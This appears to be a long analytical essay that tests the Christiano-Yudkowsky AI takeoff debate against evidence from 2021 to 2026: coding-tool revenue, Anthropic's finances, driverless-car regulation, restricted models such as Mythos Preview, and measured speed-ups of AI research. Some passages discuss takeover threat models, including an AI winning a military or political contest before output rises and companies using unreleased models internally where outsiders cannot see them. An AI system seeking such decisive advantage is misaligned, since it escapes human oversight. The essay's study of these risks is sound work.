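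AlphaGo Zero is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because it learned without human games and was useless at first. But DeepMind had already built AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero ended up only a few hundred rating points above it, which was a noticeable improvement but not a transformation. Byrnes has to argue that the AI he expects will surpass language models by a much wider margin than AlphaGo Zero surpassed Master.

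## AI coding tools, 2021 to 2026: weaker versions on sale first

Programs that write code are a better test of Christiano's argument than Go or contest mathematics, because many people would pay for even a mediocre one. There is also a forecast to test. In September 2021, a month after OpenAI released Codex, a language model trained to write code, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent part of their conversation forecasting how much it would earn.

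Codex solved about 29% of a set of short programming exercises at the first attempt, where GPT-3 had solved none. It could also write a simple asteroid game from instructions in English. Yudkowsky thought this was a surprisingly high level to appear in a day, since the best assistant on sale before it wasn't useful. Christiano replied that Codex wasn't useful either. He agreed it was a far better demonstration, but said such models improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research, so it matters how early somebody builds the first version. He thought people usually build it somewhat before it would be a really big deal, and then gradually make it a bigger deal. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more drastic happened.

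In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Codex would be worth a modest amount compared with the cost of the research. He thought its revenue might climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's revenue followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure that.

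A product that earned just under $10 million in 2021 and doubled its revenue every year would earn just under $320 million in 2026 ($10 million × 2⁵).

### From finishing lines to finishing jobs

GitHub Copilot was the first AI coding tool that many people paid for. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, built it on Codex. It suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. GitHub opened a free preview in June 2021 and a year later started charging $10 a month. By then more than a million people had tried it, and GitHub said that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where it was switched on. Its suggestions were often wrong, but a programmer could reject a bad one in a second.

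OpenAI withdrew the original Codex in March 2023 because its newer general models could do the same work. That month a startup called Anysphere launched Cursor, a code editor in which a model could write new code, change selected code and answer questions about the current file. From 2024, Cursor could also edit several files at once. It relied mostly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In 2025 the companies that make the models began selling agents. A user of Anthropic's Claude Code describes a job, and the program reads the files, makes changes, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. OpenAI reused the name Codex for a similar agent that spring.

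| Tool | Launch | What it did at first | Price per month | Reported annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 2021, paid from 2022 | Suggested the next lines | $10 | At least $200 million by mid-2024 |
| Cursor | 2023 | Wrote code and edited selected passages on request | $20 | $100 million by January 2025, $1 billion by November 2025 |
| Claude Code | 2025 | Carried out whole jobs | $20 to $200 | $1 billion by November 2025, $2.5 billion by February 2026 |
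| OpenAI's Codex agent | 2025 | Carried out whole jobs | Part of a ChatGPT subscription | No separate figure |

The Claude Code figures come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's blog post. The Copilot figure is an inference from a comparison with GitHub. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2024 that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub was reportedly earning $200 million to $300 million a year at the time of the purchase.

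These tools improved in the way Christiano described. In October 2023, researchers published a test made from real bug reports in open-source software, and the best model fixed about 2% of the bugs. Scores then rose through many intermediate levels, and two years later the best models fixed about 80% of the bugs in a somewhat easier version of the test. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and tracks the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and reached about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5.

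The pace then increased. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than its author had expected, and that Opus 4.6 was a surprise even after those expectations were raised. Someone extending the old trend would have predicted too little progress, though each model was recognizably a better version of the one before.

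The tools took longer to speed up experienced programmers. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had sped them up. A later METR study found experienced developers between 4% and 20% faster with AI. METR thinks this is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast in September 2025 and about four times as fast in April 2026. The forecasters suspect that the employees exaggerate, and one forecaster puts the true figure at about two. Even that would fit Christiano's prediction that AI would speed up programming "very significantly".

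### How far the revenue forecast missed

Claude Code was only one of several competing products, but its $2.5 billion in February 2026 was about eight times the upper limit of Christiano's curve for that whole year.

His forecast could be read as covering only the income from Codex, not from all AI coding tools. OpenAI earned almost nothing from the original Codex before withdrawing it. The fairest comparison on this narrow reading is Copilot, which GitHub built on Codex. By mid-2024 Copilot was earning at least $200 million a year, while the figure on his curve was less than $80 million. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of two or three on the narrow reading, and by much more on the broad one.

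Growing from $10 million in September 2021 to $2.5 billion in February 2026 means multiplying by about three and a half every year. Christiano correctly predicted exponential growth but got the rate wrong, which made a large difference after four years of compounding. It was an easy mistake to make. As late as December 2024, at least one other forecaster overestimated AI's scores on most tests in 2025 and badly underestimated its revenue.

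### Would Yudkowsky have won the bet?

No company publishes enough about a single coding tool to tell whether its income grew smoothly. Anthropic's total revenue is a rough substitute. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Claude Code as one of the main contributors to the company's growth, and many of Anthropic's other customers, including Cursor, also pay for its models in order to write code. (This is also why nobody should add Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's, since some of the same money would count twice.)

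Most available figures are for "annualized" revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. This exaggerates the effect of a good month. Willison (2026) points out that an extra $500 million in one month adds $6 billion to the annualized figure. He still considers Anthropic's numbers credible, because the company gave them to investors when raising money, and lying to them would be securities fraud.

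His confidence was justified. Anthropic had said that its annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. In October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. The filing reported revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June, an annual rate of about $46 billion.

In the table below, the first and fourth revenue figures are Anthropic's own, as collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The February figure is from Walker's *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (2026), and the others are estimates from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The last column shows how long revenue would take to double at the average pace since the previous figure.

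| Date | Annualized revenue | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 4 months |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 2 months |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | under 2 months |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | 4 months |
| October 2026 | $80 billion | 10 months |

Within a year, the time revenue took to double fell by more than half and then rose about sixfold, whereas on a smooth exponential it would have stayed the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the same slowdown in the quarterly accounts. Revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

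Yudkowsky has the better claim under the wording of the bet. Income grew less evenly than a steady doubling, and it jumped just after the models had surprised people who were following them closely. But the jumps made an already large business larger. No unknown product went from earning nothing to earning billions of dollars overnight, which is the kind of jump that Christiano's argument mainly rules out.

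Christiano had also warned that the bet might be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers take time to adopt a new tool, so income could rise smoothly even if the technology improved in leaps. Adoption turned out to be too fast to hide much of any leap. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of businesses worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 about a year later.

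### Selling at break-even

Christiano also expected Codex's value to be modest compared with its development cost, consistent with his view that even a hand-picked success rarely returns much more than ten times its cost.

The early tools lost money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Microsoft was losing more than $20 a month on the average Copilot user, who was paying $10. By Tully's account, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and slightly over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. That more than covered the computing, but Anthropic also had salaries and other costs to pay. Nolan reports an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the next, on revenue of $17 billion.

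Anthropic was roughly breaking even while its sales grew more than tenfold in a year. The economic models of racing firms predict this, because rivals who can build the same thing compete the profit away. Price cuts on new AI models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Yudkowsky had worried that, with more than one competitor, companies could earn much less from a tool like Codex than the value it creates, so revenue might understate how useful the technology had become.

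Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in 2026, according to Sacra. The company's operating expenses for the first nine months of the year were about $34.5 billion, and by Mowshowitz's count it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. A valuation over 40 times recent spending is hard to reconcile with Christiano's expectation, even allowing for the fact that Anthropic was picked as an example because it succeeded. He could reply that the $1.5 trillion is a bet on future products, which the company has yet to pay for. Nolan reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of further spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

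### Permission to drive

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to think that weaker AI wouldn't earn much. He argued that the economy already "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness" and rewards only amounts large enough to get around the bureaucracy. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale.

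The success of coding tools doesn't refute this, because Yudkowsky made an exception for them. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick something relatively unregulated, such as Codex or AI companions. Nobody needs a license to write software with AI. Driverless cars are a better test of what happens when a product requires permission.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, began as a research project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2023 and more than half a million a week by November 2026. At around $20 a ride, that is very roughly half a billion dollars a year, 17 years after the project began, while Claude Code was earning twice as much within a year of its release.

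Regulators are part of the reason. Waymo needed permits from two California agencies before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. A competitor, Cruise, lost its permits there in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors gave up on the business a little over a year later. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company said nobody was hurt, and by its own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. If that analysis is right, regulators took cars that were safer than human drivers off some roads, much as Yudkowsky would predict.

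But Arizona had very few rules for driverless cars, and Waymo's service there stayed small for years. The company also had to buy cars, equip them with expensive sensors and prepare for each new city. And a driverless car must be far more reliable than a coding tool, because a passenger can't reject a bad turn the way a programmer can reject a bad suggestion. AI Impacts had this difference in mind when it used driving as an example of a job that people and computers can't easily divide.

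Companies did sell weaker versions first where they could divide the task of driving. Tesla and other carmakers have sold driver-assistance systems since the mid-2010s, some for thousands of dollars, and regulators mostly allowed it because a person was still in charge of the car. The law pushed companies toward these weaker products, which they could legally sell, and away from fully self-driving cars.

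Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably be in wide use before anything drastic happened, so what mattered was whether companies could send technical improvements to cars already on the road. The situation in 2026 is closer to that than to a world in which approval comes too late, although a fleet serving a limited number of cities is hardly wide use. Yudkowsky himself listed self-driving cars and a "super Codex" when asked what he expected to see within ten years if the world hadn't ended, and said ten years was long enough for many countries to approve the cars.

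Regulation therefore seems to have delayed the driverless car business by years but not prevented it. The objection is stronger for the whole economy, because transport, construction, medicine and energy all need permission and together are a far larger part of the economy than software.

### On the way to tens of trillions

In 2023 Christiano restated his view in terms of revenue, which people can observe sooner than a change in world growth. On the slow view, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the fast view they would earn less, but its supporters didn't say how much less. He suggested that their prediction could be read as anything from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

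That range covers six factors of ten. If the fast view's probability is spread evenly across them, every tenfold increase in revenue uses up a sixth of it. Christiano guessed that large general models would earn about $1 billion in 2023, enough to have used up a third of that probability. He expected them to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner.

They reached that level sooner and then passed it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, but warned that OpenAI and Anthropic may calculate theirs differently. Adding Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic gives about $120 billion for the two companies. By Christiano's method, that total eliminates 68% of the fast view's probability and favors the slow view by about three to one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now be about 76% confident in a slow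 takeoff.

Steven Byrnes rejected the method when Christiano proposed it. He said that his belief in a fast takeoff didn't imply anything about how much money language models would earn, because he didn't think they were an early form of AGI. Similarly, the conservation of energy doesn't determine how long tritium takes to decay, so it would be silly to treat the decay time as evidence against the law. It had also been obvious for decades that ordinary software could do billions of dollars' worth of work. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He thought language models might become about as important as the internet and then stop improving.

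Christiano asked what principle would let AI that wasn't AGI reach $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. If such systems transformed the world, he no longer saw why it mattered that AGI hadn't arrived.

Byrnes is right that predicting the first billion dollars deserves little credit. The next hundred billion is more informative, because it wasn't obvious in advance that a system trained to imitate text could do a programmer's job well enough to earn that much. But the two views disagree most sharply about the range between $1 trillion and tens of trillions, which AI hasn't reached.

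Revenue would have to grow more than 80-fold to reach $10 trillion. If it grew tenfold every year, as Anthropic's did for several years, that would take about two years. At Anthropic's pace between July and October 2026, it would take more than five years. The AI Futures Project, which now uses revenue as one way to forecast when AI will automate programming, expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

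The rest of the economy has barely responded so far. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, by the government's revised estimate. That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output would take more than 16 years to double, and Christiano's test requires world output to double in four. Part of the growth also came from companies' spending on AI. Building a data center adds to output whether or not the models make anyone more productive. American workers produced only 2.1% more per hour than a year before.

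In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on an earlier sign. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but said that if AI clearly caused it, rather than a rebound from a pandemic, he would admit that events were starting to look like Christiano's prediction. World output has not yet grown that fast.

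### If superintelligence comes before wide adoption

Some forecasters accept that weaker AI came first and sold well, but still expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. They think superintelligence may be only a few years away, and that output will double in a year or less once it exists. Weaker systems would then have too little time to spread through the economy and double output first. On this view, every sign that AI is improving faster than expected makes a slow takeoff less likely, even if the improvement is smooth.

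If the first one-year doubling of world output begins in 2032, a four-year doubling would have to begin by 2028 to finish first, so world growth would need to rise from about 3% a year to an average of 19% almost immediately. If the one-year doubling begins in 2045, there is plenty of time for a four-year doubling before it. Christiano conceded something similar in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked what would follow if everything went wild in 2025 instead of 2055, he said his prediction would then have been wrong, because some of its important assumptions would have failed.

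Economic output may also be a poor guide to who is in control. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, although the Industrial Revolution was still decades away and world output had hardly begun to accelerate. An AI, or a group of people using one, might similarly win a political or military contest before it had any visible effect on growth. A critic replied that growth had already picked up by then in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, which was extraordinary by earlier standards. If AI follows that pattern, the early signs will appear in the leading countries or companies before they appear in world output.

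Coding tools make this problem worse for Christiano. They are the clearest case of a weaker version that people built and sold first, and AI companies also use them to build the next version. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A weaker version that mainly sped up hospitals or factories would raise output without much changing when superintelligence arrives, but one that speeds up AI research brings superintelligence closer and leaves the economy less time to double.

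How much closer is uncertain. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. If events continue at about three-quarters of the speed in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, this would happen in mid-2027. One of its forecasters is more cautious and gives a 60% chance of it happening by January 2030 and 80% by 2035, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group has also changed its model to include the time it takes to train a new system after someone thinks of a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

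## Models withheld from sale in 2026

An AI company can also build a weaker version and keep it to itself. Christiano's argument holds only if the weaker version exists before the stronger one and people outside the company see and use the weaker version early enough to change the world. A model on general sale normally meets both conditions. But in 2026, AI companies built several models that most customers could not buy.

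### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said its hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. It instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a program limited to a few major technology companies. The companies used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and Anthropic provided up to $100 million of free use.

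On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a website on national security law, said the result was in practice a licensing system.

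So the public waited nine weeks for something like Mythos Preview, and the government's order then interrupted sales for 19 days. Both delays are short compared with the years Christiano had in mind, but how much they matter depends on how far ahead the model was.

To attack a program, a hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already out, was about three months ahead. Customers who couldn't get Mythos could use a model roughly four months behind it, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

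Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools.

Seven months is far short of a discontinuity as AI Impacts defines it. An unfinished version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.6, which was already notably better at hacking than earlier models, since February. But the practical change was larger than it looks on the index. Mythos could often write exploits that let it run any code it liked on the target, which earlier models could rarely do. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a whole attack on a simulated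 network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses for testing, which no other model had done.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Mythos was on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that it crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became "quite scary". This roughly matches Yudkowsky's description of smooth progress in the technology combined with a sudden change in what people could do with it. Crossing the threshold also made Mythos harder to sell, whereas the imagined gun became worth more to its maker when it crossed its threshold.

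### The pause in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Its own researchers may therefore start using a model two weeks after it is ready, while the public waits for as long as the filters take. Waiting for the filters is a precaution against misuse, but it lengthens the time when a model exists but outsiders can't buy it.

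The training delay probably won't slow the research much. Smaller projects continue at Anthropic in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

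### Why a company might not want to sell

A company might withhold a model even if nobody was worried about misuse. It has a limited number of chips, and those serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, even though the software itself can be copied for free. Its customers may also include rivals, who could use the model in their own research or train their own models on its output, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing.

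Suppose that a model would earn *v* a month on sale and that its successor will earn *w* a month. Each month that the company keeps the model for its own research brings the successor forward by *f* months. Keeping it for *T* months then costs *vT* in lost sales and gains (*w* − *v*) × *fT*, because the better product replaces the worse one that much sooner. Keeping it pays if

*w* ÷ *v* > 1 + 1 ÷ *f*.

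If three months of internal use bring the successor forward by one month, the successor has to earn more than four times as much. If internal use doubles the speed of research, so that two months' work takes one, *f* is 1 and the successor has to earn only twice as much. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025, so neither ratio is far-fetched.

This toy calculation shows two things that Christiano's financing argument left out. A weaker version that is good at AI research may be worth building for that alone, even if no one ever buys it. Anything that reduces *v*, such as a government order or a safeguard that annoys buyers, also makes keeping the model in-house more attractive. Yudkowsky expected regulators to hold back useful AI until it was too late to matter. The restrictions of 2026 did hold back sales, but mostly left companies free to use the same models themselves.

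The need for money and competition from rivals limit how much a company can withhold. Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more and needs customers or investors to pay for it. If a rival sells a model only four months behind, customers will buy that instead. I know of no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model mainly to use it for research, and the reason Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos fits the test results. The remaining question is how much the companies gain from using their unsold models internally, whatever their motives for not selling them.

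### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents had completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did this without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

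These rates are much lower than benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam concludes that real research is far messier than the tests. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work, but an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot.

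METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of many benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

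The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

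If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
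2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so the work has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings the estimate to about ten times today.

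Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. However, that estimate depends on a very simple model, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized an earlier survey of this kind because it was unclear what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. The agreement between the two numbers is therefore weak support for either.

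Still, AI R&D is clearly accelerating, and the pace surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

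### Yudkowsky's laboratory and the real ones

Yudkowsky, replying to the 2018 essay, described a forerunner that never reaches the market. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagines an AI inside DeepMind that works on a dozen other experiments and tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The developers then use the next generation on itself, get excited, and give it ten times the computing power while they argue about whether to tell anyone outside. In another example, the operators have an AI that is impressive but can't yet save the world, and they keep quiet about it because demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention.

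He stressed that these were only examples of how a technical forerunner could exist without much effect. They have held up well, since companies used their strongest models of 2026 internally to build the next ones before most people could use them.

But the real companies have been much less secretive than his imaginary one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview when it restricted it, and OpenAI published its agents' failure rates. Both companies had rivals close behind, and their internal models were improved versions of products already on sale. A prototype months ahead of the products fits both Christiano's account and Yudkowsky's, but Yudkowsky's also requires the lead to grow until it is decisive.

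The gap between a company's best models and the ones it sells could grow both because the company waits longer to sell them and because progress speeds up. If a company sells its models two months after they are ready and progress continues at the old pace, customers are two months behind. If it waits six months and progress is twice as fast, they are a year behind, measured in progress at the old pace. A longer delay therefore matters more when AI research is accelerating.

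### The condition Christiano set in 2021

Christiano said in 2021 that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly did. So far, developers have instead started using AI for research when it was only slightly helpful and used it more as it improved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers in the chatbot years copying short snippets of code into their editors. By June 2026, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Refusing to sell a model doesn't meet Christiano's condition, which concerns the use of AI for research.

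Suppose companies agreed to a long ban on using AI for AI research but kept buying chips and improving their models by other means. When the ban ended, they might get several years' worth of research help at once. Amodei has proposed a milder rule, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A rule like this slows every step but doesn't skip any, so it carries less risk of so much help arriving at once.

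In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, Christiano himself now urges companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. This would stop progress itself, not just the use of AI to make it, but it conflicts somewhat with his old warning if the supply of chips keeps growing in the meantime. He can answer that the risk of a jump later is better than the risk he sees now. He gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

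That forecast is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, because superintelligence by late 2027 would probably leave no time for world output to double over four years first. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. He used to give a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and he now gives about the same chance to one within the next year alone.

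### Who could see it

Anthropic's internal models continue the faster trend, which rules out the explanation that there was a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz says in his post on the METR findings that you could argue for that explanation if you looked only at the models Anthropic had released.

Anthropic's public statements lagged too. Its safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the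 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders learned this fairly quickly, less than four months after July 15, because Anthropic gave METR partial access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Company leaders had also been giving public warnings. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. But a chief executive's warning is easier to dismiss than a product that anyone can try.

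Sarma and colleagues consider the speed-up of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and think AI companies are best placed to track it. They say outsiders' estimates, based on indirect signals, will be far less reliable. They also acknowledge that a company might not volunteer the information because competitors and regulators would read it.

Christiano had suggested using sales, one of those indirect signals, to tell the two views apart, but sales don't include AI companies' use of their own models. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. In the November interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Internal use may partly explain the slowdown, but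 customers may also be slow to adopt new models or want things that METR's well-specified tasks don't measure.
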